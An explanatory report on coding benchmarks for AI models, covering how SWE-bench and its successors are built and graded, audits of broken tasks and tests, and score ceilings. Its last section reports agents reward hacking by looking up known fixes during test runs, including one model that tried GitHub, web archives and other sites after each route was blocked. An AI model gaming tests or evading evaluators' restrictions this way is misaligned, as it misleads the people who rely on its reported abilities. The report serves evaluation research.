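# Coding benchmark scores as evidence of what frontier AI models can do

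## What does a coding benchmark score count?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way to check the answers. Researchers give the tasks to several AI models and count how many each one solves. The models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and write text, including code, in reply to a prompt. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish coding scores when they release new models. People use those scores to rank models, track progress and sometimes argue that a company should release a model or hold it back.

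A coding benchmark score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes every grading test. A model that passes 300 of 500 tasks scores 60%.

Researchers often used to grade a program by how closely its text resembled a reference answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. They also found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. So they graded each program by running it against a set of tests, which is also how software teams usually decide whether to accept new code.

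Most of the benchmarks that developers cite today test an agent, meaning a model run in a loop in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code until it submits an answer. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a fairly plain harness on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it reports its own runs of that widely used benchmark. The prompt describes the problem, the code repository, the tools for running shell commands and for viewing and editing files, and a budget of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). After each action, the model receives the output and a reminder of its remaining budget. If it goes past 2 million fresh tokens, or 20 million re-read from a cache, it has to submit whatever it has. Each run takes place in a container,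 an isolated software environment, with no network access.

The same model can also run inside other harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and Epoch AI publishes some results for those too. A published agent score therefore measures a model and a harness together.

### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench made repository work the normal test. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features as "issues". A contributor with a fix submits a "pull request", a bundle of code changes, which the maintainers merge if they accept it.

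The team collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files, which left 11,407. They split each one into two patches, which are files that list lines to add and remove. The test patch holds the changes to test files, and the gold patch holds the rest of the human-written change, which serves as the task's reference solution. They then ran the tests with and without the gold patch, and kept a task only if the gold patch made at least one failing test pass. They also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that exists only in the human fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

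One of them comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a routine called HuberRegressor crashed when the input data consisted of true/false values, although a similar routine, LinearRegression, converts such values to numbers automatically. A model attempting this task receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It does not receive the gold patch or the hidden tests, which grade its submission.

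Claude 2, an Anthropic model of 2023, produced a patch for this issue. It was not working as an agent: it received the file that the human fix had changed and wrote its answer in one go, whereas an agent would have had to find the file and could have tried out its change first. Claude 2 added a small helper function that converts true/false values to decimal numbers. The human fix got the same effect more neatly, by passing an extra argument to a check that the routine already made. The difference in style has no bearing on the grade. Grading goes like this:

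1. The grading script resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs it in a matching software environment.
2. It applies the test patch, so the hidden tests are now in place.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch has formatting errors, the script attempts a mechanical repair, and if the patch still does not apply, the task scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and compares the results with two lists recorded when the team ran the gold patch.

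One list holds the fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it. These check whether the reported problem is gone. The other holds the pass-to-pass tests, which passed before and after the fix. These check whether the change broke anything else. The scikit-learn task has one fail-to-pass test and nine pass-to-pass tests. Claude 2's patch passed all ten, so the task counts as resolved. If any test had failed or been missing from the log, the task would have counted as unresolved.

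That task is fairly typical in size. The median SWE-bench task has an issue of 140 words, a codebase of about 400,000 lines and a gold patch that changes around 15 lines in a single function. It has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

### Why a nearly complete fix scores zero

Another task in the same set concerns Sphinx, a documentation generator. The issue reported that Sphinx formatted one kind of heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work, edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. It therefore failed a test that checks the output with the setting off, and the task scored zero, the same as if the model had submitted nothing.

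Jimenez and colleagues sorted patches that applied successfully into six outcomes. The counts below are for 1,078 patches by Claude 2, again with the relevant files supplied.

| Outcome | Fail-to-pass tests | Pass-to-pass tests | Patches | Credit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | all pass | all pass | 110 | 1 |
| Breaking resolved | all pass | at least one fails | 26 | 0 |
| Partially resolved | some pass | all pass | 15 | 0 |
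| Work in progress | some pass | at least one fails | 20 | 0 |
| No-op | none pass | all pass | 471 | 0 |
| Regression | none pass | at least one fails | 436 | 0 |

The published score is 110 divided by all 2,294 tasks, or 4.8%. The 61 patches that made some progress on the issue without passing every test add nothing to it. If each had earned full credit, the score would have been about 7.5%.

A benchmark could instead report the share of tests passed. The 2021 paper introducing APPS, a collection of programming problems, reported that figure alongside the strict one because so few solutions passed every test. Chen and colleagues dropped it and kept only what they call strict accuracy. Strictness matters for SWE-bench because, on a task with the median counts of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that changes nothing would pass 51 of 52 tests, or 98%.

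Every task has the same weight in the pass rate, whether the fix changes one line or several files. One task is therefore worth 0.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks and about 1.5 on a benchmark of 66.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a score also depends on how many tries each task gets. The standard notation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers per task, counting the c answers that pass, and averaging this quantity over all tasks:

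pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model gets a task right in 2 of 10 tries, its pass@1 on that task is 0.2, but its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Codex, the model in that 2021 paper, solved 28.8% of problems at pass@1 and 46.8% at pass@10. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) Pass rates in agent benchmarks are normally pass@1, often averaged over several complete runs.

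### The main families of benchmark

The earliest benchmarks that still shape the field used single-function problems. Chen and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that is now mostly of historical interest, in 2021. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description, such as returning the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the body, and an average of 7.7 tests check it. The model has no other files to read and no tools to use, so HumanEval leaves out nearly everything about working in an existing program.

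Contest problems are harder puzzles of the same self-contained kind. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 of them from the programming competition websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model reads a problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs, then writes a program that must pass about 17 tests on average. Each problem has a contest date, so an evaluator can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench also tests whether a model can repair a faulty program, predict what a given program will output, and work out the right output for a given input. It leaves out problems with more than one acceptable answer because they can't be graded by comparing outputs. Contest problems don't involve large codebases, so they don't test whether a model can find where a change should go.

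The SWE-bench benchmarks test models on issues from code repositories. The original set dates from 2023, but its successor, SWE-bench Verified, became better known. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its own risk assessments but found that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, for instance because a test required an error message that the issue never mentioned. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI screened the tasks with the help of SWE-bench's creators. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience, each of whom had to pass a qualifying test based on 50 problems that its engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen problems. They gave separate ratings from 0 to 3 for how underspecified the issue was and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how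 long a developer would need for the fix.

OpenAI discarded any problem that at least one of the three reviewers had rated 2 or 3, along with any that had another major flaw. This removed 68.3% of the 1,699 problems and left roughly 540. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks (over an hour of work) as it could and chose the rest at random. The resulting set leans towards short tasks. Reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and 45 would take over an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the Verified set, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench with the best open-source harness OpenAI tried.

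Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to build a harder version. The team, from the data company Scale AI, excluded fixes of ten lines or fewer, and their gold patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. The 1,865 problems fall into three groups:

- 731 public problems, which anyone can download and which come from 11 open-source repositories
- 276 commercial problems from the private code of startups, for which Scale AI publishes scores but not the code
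- 858 held-out problems, which Scale AI keeps back to check later whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones

A "SWE-bench Pro" score without further description usually refers to the 731 public problems. Scores on the commercial problems can be much lower. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the commercial ones.

Each SWE-bench Pro task comes with more explanation than an ordinary GitHub issue. People rewrote the problem statement, added requirements based on the tests and, where needed, listed the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. Deng and colleagues state that the benchmark therefore measures whether a model can carry out a well-described change, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. The original SWE-bench and the Verified set contain only Python tasks. SWE-bench Pro also includes Go, JavaScript and TypeScript,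 and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages. Grading by tests also leaves out qualities that tests do not check, such as readability.

Terminal tasks give the agent a command line and a goal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task in Terminal-Bench, the main benchmark of this kind: a written instruction, a container to work in, a test suite that checks whether the agent has done the job, and a reference solution. The tasks go beyond writing code and include compiling software, training a model, configuring a system and debugging a broken environment. Experts write them by hand instead of extracting them from a project's history. Terminal-Bench does not cover work that needs a graphical interface.

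The set of tasks changes over time, so a score needs a version number. Snorkel AI, which funds work on Terminal-Bench, reports on its page *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that the benchmark started with 80 tasks in May 2025, grew to 89 that November, and restarted with 74 new ones in July 2026. Version 4.0 cut these to 66 in August. The page's leaderboard lists a harness and an effort setting for every model. The top entry is Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code at maximum effort, with 64.8%. That score must be an average over repeated runs, because solving 42 of 66 tasks would give 63.6% and solving 43 would give 65.2%.

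Several newer benchmarks differ from the usual short task with a pass-or-fail test suite. Outsiders cannot see the code in the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 long tasks on which agents use 27.2 million tokens on average, and in June 2026 the best agents solved fewer than 30% of them. Scale AI's SWE-Atlas-QnA consists of technical questions, and graders mark the answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. Senior SWE-bench's "tasteful solve rate" measures more than whether the code works.

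### Which benchmarks are in use in December 2026

Three large American developers released new top models in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google's Gemini 4 models Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between the 10th and the 18th. TecAdmin (2026), a technical website, compiled the headline figures from the companies' announcements. They are the developers' own numbers, and a roundup of this sort quotes only some of them, but none of the coding scores it picked out comes from SWE-bench or its offshoots. Taking those announcements together with what independent evaluators publish, these are the main benchmarks a reader will meet:

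- FrontierSWE v2, on which Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%, against 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.
- FrontierCode 2.0, a set of software engineering tasks by the company Cognition. OpenAI quotes it for GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper sibling of Astra, which it puts within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1. Google gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen 57%, against 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.
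- SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report on a model for scientific work, used both in August, with a small open harness called Mini-SWE-Agent.
- SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI still lists, now with the label "Flawed". It runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines.

The most prominent independent comparison of coding agents, the Coding Agent Index, combines several of these. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes rankings, runs the index. On 24 November 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* showed version 2.1, which combines the company's own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 (132 tasks), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 tasks), and the company's adjusted version of SWE-Atlas-QnA (124 tasks). Each agent attempts every task three times. Each component's score is the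 mean over those attempts, and the index is the plain average of the three component scores.

The index weights its components equally, so a task's weight depends on which component it belongs to. One Terminal-Bench task is worth half a point of the index, and one FrontierCode task is worth a quarter of a point. Google reports 58.6 on this index for Gemini 4 Neon. That score is an average over three kinds of work, including answering questions, rather than a pass rate, so readers cannot work out from it how many tasks of any one kind the agent solved.

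## Are the tasks and their tests sound?

A pass rate depends on the hidden tests to tell correct code from incorrect code. A task is broken if its tests or instructions cause correct solutions to fail or wrong ones to pass. Benchmarks built from GitHub are prone to both problems because contributors write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular fix and have no reason to make them work for every other possible fix.

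OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July, and each time it stopped recommending the benchmark. Other groups have checked the same benchmarks in other ways. Their estimates of the share of faulty tasks range from about 4% to 66%, mostly because they examined different tasks and defined faults differently.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before the first audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem that one of them raised.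 The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. One example, pylint-4551, involves Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and comes with a program that draws diagrams of a codebase's structure. The issue was a request for these diagrams to show type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions but the test file imports by name. A model could produce correct diagrams and still score zero, because the test file crashes when it can't find a function of that name. Both SWE-bench's creators and OpenAI's reviewers had screened the task and kept it.

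In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One example is sympy-18199, from a Python algebra library. The pull request behind it fixed three separate issues with a function that finds the whole numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder on division by p. The task description covers only one of these issues, a missing solution of zero. Models often fixed that correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The last 7 flawed tasks had miscellaneous problems.

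The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model tended to fail them. Tasks that reject correct solutions are very likely to end up in that group. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit didn't review the other 362. Tasks with tests that are too easy to pass would rarely have been in the sample, so the audit provides little evidence about whether scores are too high.

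### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

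An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for each task, and picked out 286 that looked suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, and could run tests in the repository and check whether nearby code settled an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision on each task, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

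OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories, which affect scores in different directions.

| Category | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't give, as in pylint-4551 | Down |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that the prompt omits and a solver couldn't reasonably infer, as in sympy-18199 | Down |
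| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Down |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes | Up |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt. The prompt for a task from the OpenLibrary project specified a single space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

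The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers picked these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, against 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Both figures may be too low because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tasks that incomplete solutions pass easily produce few failures. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no closer review.

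OpenAI had a commercial reason to want SWE-bench Pro gone, so its audit needs support from people without that interest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-bench Pro component of Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other components. In mid-June, before the audit came out, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. The switch raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76, past Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

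### What other reviewers found

Some of the best support comes from Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro and had the most to lose from the criticism. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI reviewed all 731 public tasks. Language-model agents looked for faults, and 23 contracted engineers then spent 404 hours judging what the agents had flagged. If an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve the task from the new text. The edit was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

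The team repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because the largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading scripts or the container that may never have caused a wrong grade. Some scripts, for example, ran the tests for a whole repository and could run out of memory or time. The categories that match OpenAI's allow a fairer comparison. In 156 tasks (21%) the instruction omitted or contradicted something that the tests checked, and in 34 (5%) the tests were inadequate, usually because they left part of the change unchecked. OpenAI's two reviews found similar rates, even though the two groups have opposite interests, with 23% to 25% of tasks in the three categories that lower scores and 4% to 9% in the one that raises them.

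In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but only for overly strict tests. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. They flagged a task only if both models answered yes. On tasks that human reviews and agent results had already settled, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

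The two researchers also tested the flags by running code. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests on 108 of the flagged Verified tasks without dropping anything the description required, then regraded 2,186 old patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. Of these, 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the originals were fair, so they also made the model loosen the tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. There, 29% passed, and most of the ones they inspected had missed a related case. The gap is decent evidence that the flags identify a real problem, but it isn't fully independent, because the model that loosened the tests had also been one of the judges. If every newly passing patch deserved credit, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat this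 as an upper limit.

Epoch AI's review came earlier and was more favourable. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved. They checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid, counting borderline cases as invalid to avoid underestimating the error rate. Applying the same rate to the other unsolved tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark. Assuming it also held for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the figure to 10%, so they settled on 5% to 10%. Epoch AI still quotes this estimate on its benchmark page.

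The lowest figure comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In a larger study of whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code, it also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them (3.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 18%).

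### Tests that let wrong solutions through

Fewer groups have measured the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. The main attempt on SWE-bench Verified is SWE-ABS, which used language models to write extra tests aimed at plausible but wrong patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the originals, or about 20%. But stricter tests can easily reject correct patches too. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests were tied to details of the reference fix, and they had to revise or remove those tests. The 20% figure therefore depends on how well they found and fixed such tests.

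A task that Scale AI discarded from SWE-bench Pro shows how tests can be too weak. It asks for a new cache in flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. A cache stores recent results so that they don't have to be looked up again. The hidden tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes all of them.

Datacurve measured both faults on the same submissions. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and asked a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and the judge can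 be wrong too. According to the write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer (Shi, 2026, *DeepSWE*), the company's later technical report calls these figures disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is not the same as a true error rate. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for models that write tests, provides some outside support for DeepSWE. It used a language model to score the quality of existing tests and kept 110 of 113 DeepSWE tasks, but only 461 of 731 from SWE-bench Pro.

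### Why the rates differ

| Who | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 Verified tasks that o3 often failed | Material flaw in tests or description | 59.4% of tasks |
| Brand and Denain | 40 Verified tasks that no top submission solved | Unclear issue or overly restrictive tests | 35% of tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 Verified tasks | A reasonable correct fix could fail | 23% of tasks |
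| METR | 31 failed patches on 27 Verified issues | A maintainer would accept the failed patch | 3.7% of issues |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 suspicious Pro tasks | Any of four faults | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 public Pro tasks | A reasonable correct fix could fail | 35% of tasks |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 public Pro tasks | The task needed a change or had to go | 66% of tasks |
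| Datacurve, in VentureBeat | 900 attempts on 30 random Pro tasks | Tests and judge disagreed | 24% wrongly failed, 8.5% wrongly passed |

The share of tasks flagged depends most on which tasks reviewers check. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Starting from the failures of strong models will therefore produce a much higher rate than looking at the whole benchmark.

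This probably also explains part of METR's result. Its study used models from mid-2024 to late 2025. Weaker models fail many tasks because their code is wrong, so unfair rejections make up a small share of their failures. As models improve, the fair failures disappear, so an audit a year later can find that a larger share of failures are unfair even if the tasks haven't changed.

The standards differ too. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task if at least one reasonable fix would fail its tests, even if nearly every developer would write a fix that passes. METR's maintainers applied a much tougher standard, since a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style. Datacurve's figures are shares of attempts, while most of the others are shares of tasks.

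### How high can a score go?

If some tasks reject correct solutions, even a perfect programmer can't score 100% without guessing what the tests check for. The February audit gives a rough ceiling for SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, 2.7 points lower.

For SWE-bench Pro, low-coverage tasks have to stay in the calculation, because a model can pass them easily. That leaves the three categories that lower scores:

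- In the agent-assisted review, 27.4% − 4.1% = 23.3% of tasks, which gives a ceiling of 76.7%.
- In the engineers' review, 34.1% − 9.4% = 24.7% of tasks, which gives a ceiling of 75.3%.

The best reported score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is above both ceilings (561 and 551 tasks). A model with that score must have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered unfair, depending on the ceiling, and more if it failed any they considered sound.

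Guessing could explain how a model scores 80.3% on Pro even though some of its tasks are unfair. A broken task can still accept some correct solutions, and models often choose the same names and formats as the original developers. On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu had flagged, compared with 88% of the others. A model that solved 95% of the sound Pro tasks would reach 80.3% overall by solving roughly a third of the unfair ones, about the same rate as for the flagged tasks on Verified.

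Another possibility is that models knew the answers from training or looked them up during the run. OpenAI suspected this on Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6 points, that the company had considered almost impossible.

The reviewers may also have called some sound tasks broken. When Scale AI's engineers reviewed the tasks its agents had flagged, they found that the complaint didn't hold for 45 of them. The subtraction is also approximate, because engineers often gave a task several labels and OpenAI reported only the most common one. A task with both weak and overly strict tests could therefore be counted in either group.

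These explanations can all be true at once, and the audits don't show how much each contributes. The ceiling is best read as a rough guide to where scores stop being informative. Above about 75% on the original SWE-bench Pro, or 84% on Verified, a gain may come as easily from better guesses or prior knowledge of the answers as from better programming.

Scale AI's repairs give some idea of how models perform without the unfair tasks. One task asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required it to report "Sample" for a folder called Sample.app, but the instruction didn't mention removing the ending. Every agent setup the team tried had failed. After the team added that detail, all five systems it ran solved the task. Dan and colleagues examined 27 instruction repairs, 18 of them to tasks that every earlier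 setup had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain.

That result suggests that flaws in the tasks caused most of the strongest models' remaining failures on the old version. It is weaker evidence that these models can solve almost any problem of this kind, because the public repositories and their fixes are older than the models, which may have learned some of the answers in training.

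## Did the model solve the tasks or find the answers?

Repository benchmarks mostly use bugs that somebody has already fixed in public, so a model can get the solutions without working them out. Training contamination occurs when the model's training data contains the benchmark's problems or solutions. Answer lookup occurs when the agent finds the existing solution during the test run. Lookup is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

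Memorised answers and answers available in the test environment need different remedies. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent that can read the fix in its test environment doesn't need to have memorised anything. Cutting off internet access doesn't affect what a model remembers.

### What models remember from training

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own model. One SWE-bench Verified task, taken from the Python web framework Django, has hidden tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. The parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning anyway, along with a correct guess that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI attributes this to the model's exposure to Django's release notes, and uses the case to illustrate how GPT-5.2 could have solved the 31 tasks that had seemed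 almost impossible.

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models in February 2026 about every task in SWE-bench Verified. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded every reply from "none" to "strong" by how much new information about the task it revealed. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

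All three models could reproduce either the human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a sentence from a Django issue about logging in without a username. It named the right file and method and wrote out the condition that the human fix had added. That condition also covers a missing password, which the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
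- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another Django task's description and the corrected pattern that Django now uses to check usernames.

These examples are good evidence that the models have memorized some answers, but they don't show how much this raises scores. OpenAI didn't publish a count of the tasks with strong recall or compare scores with and without the remembered material. A model that recites a patch after 15 turns of prompting may not recall it while working on the issue, or may be able to solve the issue anyway. Looking only for remembered patches could also understate the effect, since GPT-5.2 needed to remember only a line in the release notes to pass the `edit_only` task. OpenAI also left reasoning models out of the questioning, although companies usually advertise those models' coding scores.

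Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories to get closer to measuring how much models rely on recognizing them. They reworded each issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. For example, Django's QuerySet class might become LedgerSuite. They kept the bug and the tests the same. Four models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) scored between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points lower on the disguised version of SWE-bench Verified, and renaming lowered scores more than any other single change.

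Disguised code might be harder to work with, so the team ran the same test on tasks created after the models' release. The agents took more steps on those tasks, but their pass rate did not fall, so the lost points on SWE-bench Verified probably came from familiarity with the original code. But familiarity includes more than knowing the answer. A model that has learned where things are in Django will have the same advantage in real Django work, so the 6 to 14 points probably overstate what memorised solutions add. All four models are also weaker than the ones at the top of today's leaderboards.

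OpenAI's interrogation found that contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch. Answer lookup was the larger problem on that benchmark.

### How agents find the fix during a run

The repository in each task container normally includes its history, a record of every change made to the project. Benchmark builders reset the files to their state before the fix, but unless they also clean the history, it still contains the later changes, including the fix. An agent with internet access can also find the fix on GitHub or in a newer release of the software.

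Looking up a bug's later fix counts as cheating, even though looking things up is a normal part of programming. The US standards agency NIST explains in its account of cheating in agent tests that a developer fixing a new bug can't look ahead and copy a later fix.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a coding model that the company Poolside was training. The model's SWE-bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, but its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way. The agent had been searching the repository's history for the fix. When the team removed that history, the agent tried to get the project from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, it tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and package registries, though not every attempt succeeded.

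The timing suggests that the habit comes from training. Poolside was using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the reward in this kind of training usually depends on passing tests. If copying the fix passes the tests, training encourages copying.

### Cursor's measurement

In June 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and trains its own coding models, published a study of how much looking up answers raises benchmark scores. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) used an AI agent to audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at "max" reasoning effort, the highest setting for how much computation the model spends before and while it answers. The auditor saw the task and everything Opus had done, but not whether Opus had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. In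 57% of all transcripts, Opus found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% of all transcripts, it found the fix in the repository's history.

Sometimes an agent could tell from its environment that a solution existed. One SWE-bench Multilingual task uses a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on the machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution. In another case, an agent found a website that mirrored the benchmark and displayed its hidden tests and gold patch.

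Cursor then reran the benchmark with the repository history removed and network access limited to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Other testers have seen similar drops. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 21.5 points lower on *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a cleaned version of the benchmark, than on the original.

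The 63% is the share of successes in which Opus 4.8 looked up the answer, while the 14-point drop is how far its score fell in the sealed setup. A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 successes, and 63% of those is about 400. Sealing reduced the number of solved tasks by only about 103. Assuming the audited transcripts are the ones behind the 87.1%, the model still solved roughly three quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer. Either it could have worked out those fixes all along, or it remembered them from training, which sealing can't prevent.

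Cursor published a fuller comparison for SWE-bench Multilingual, covering 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Five of them show how the leak can change a ranking.

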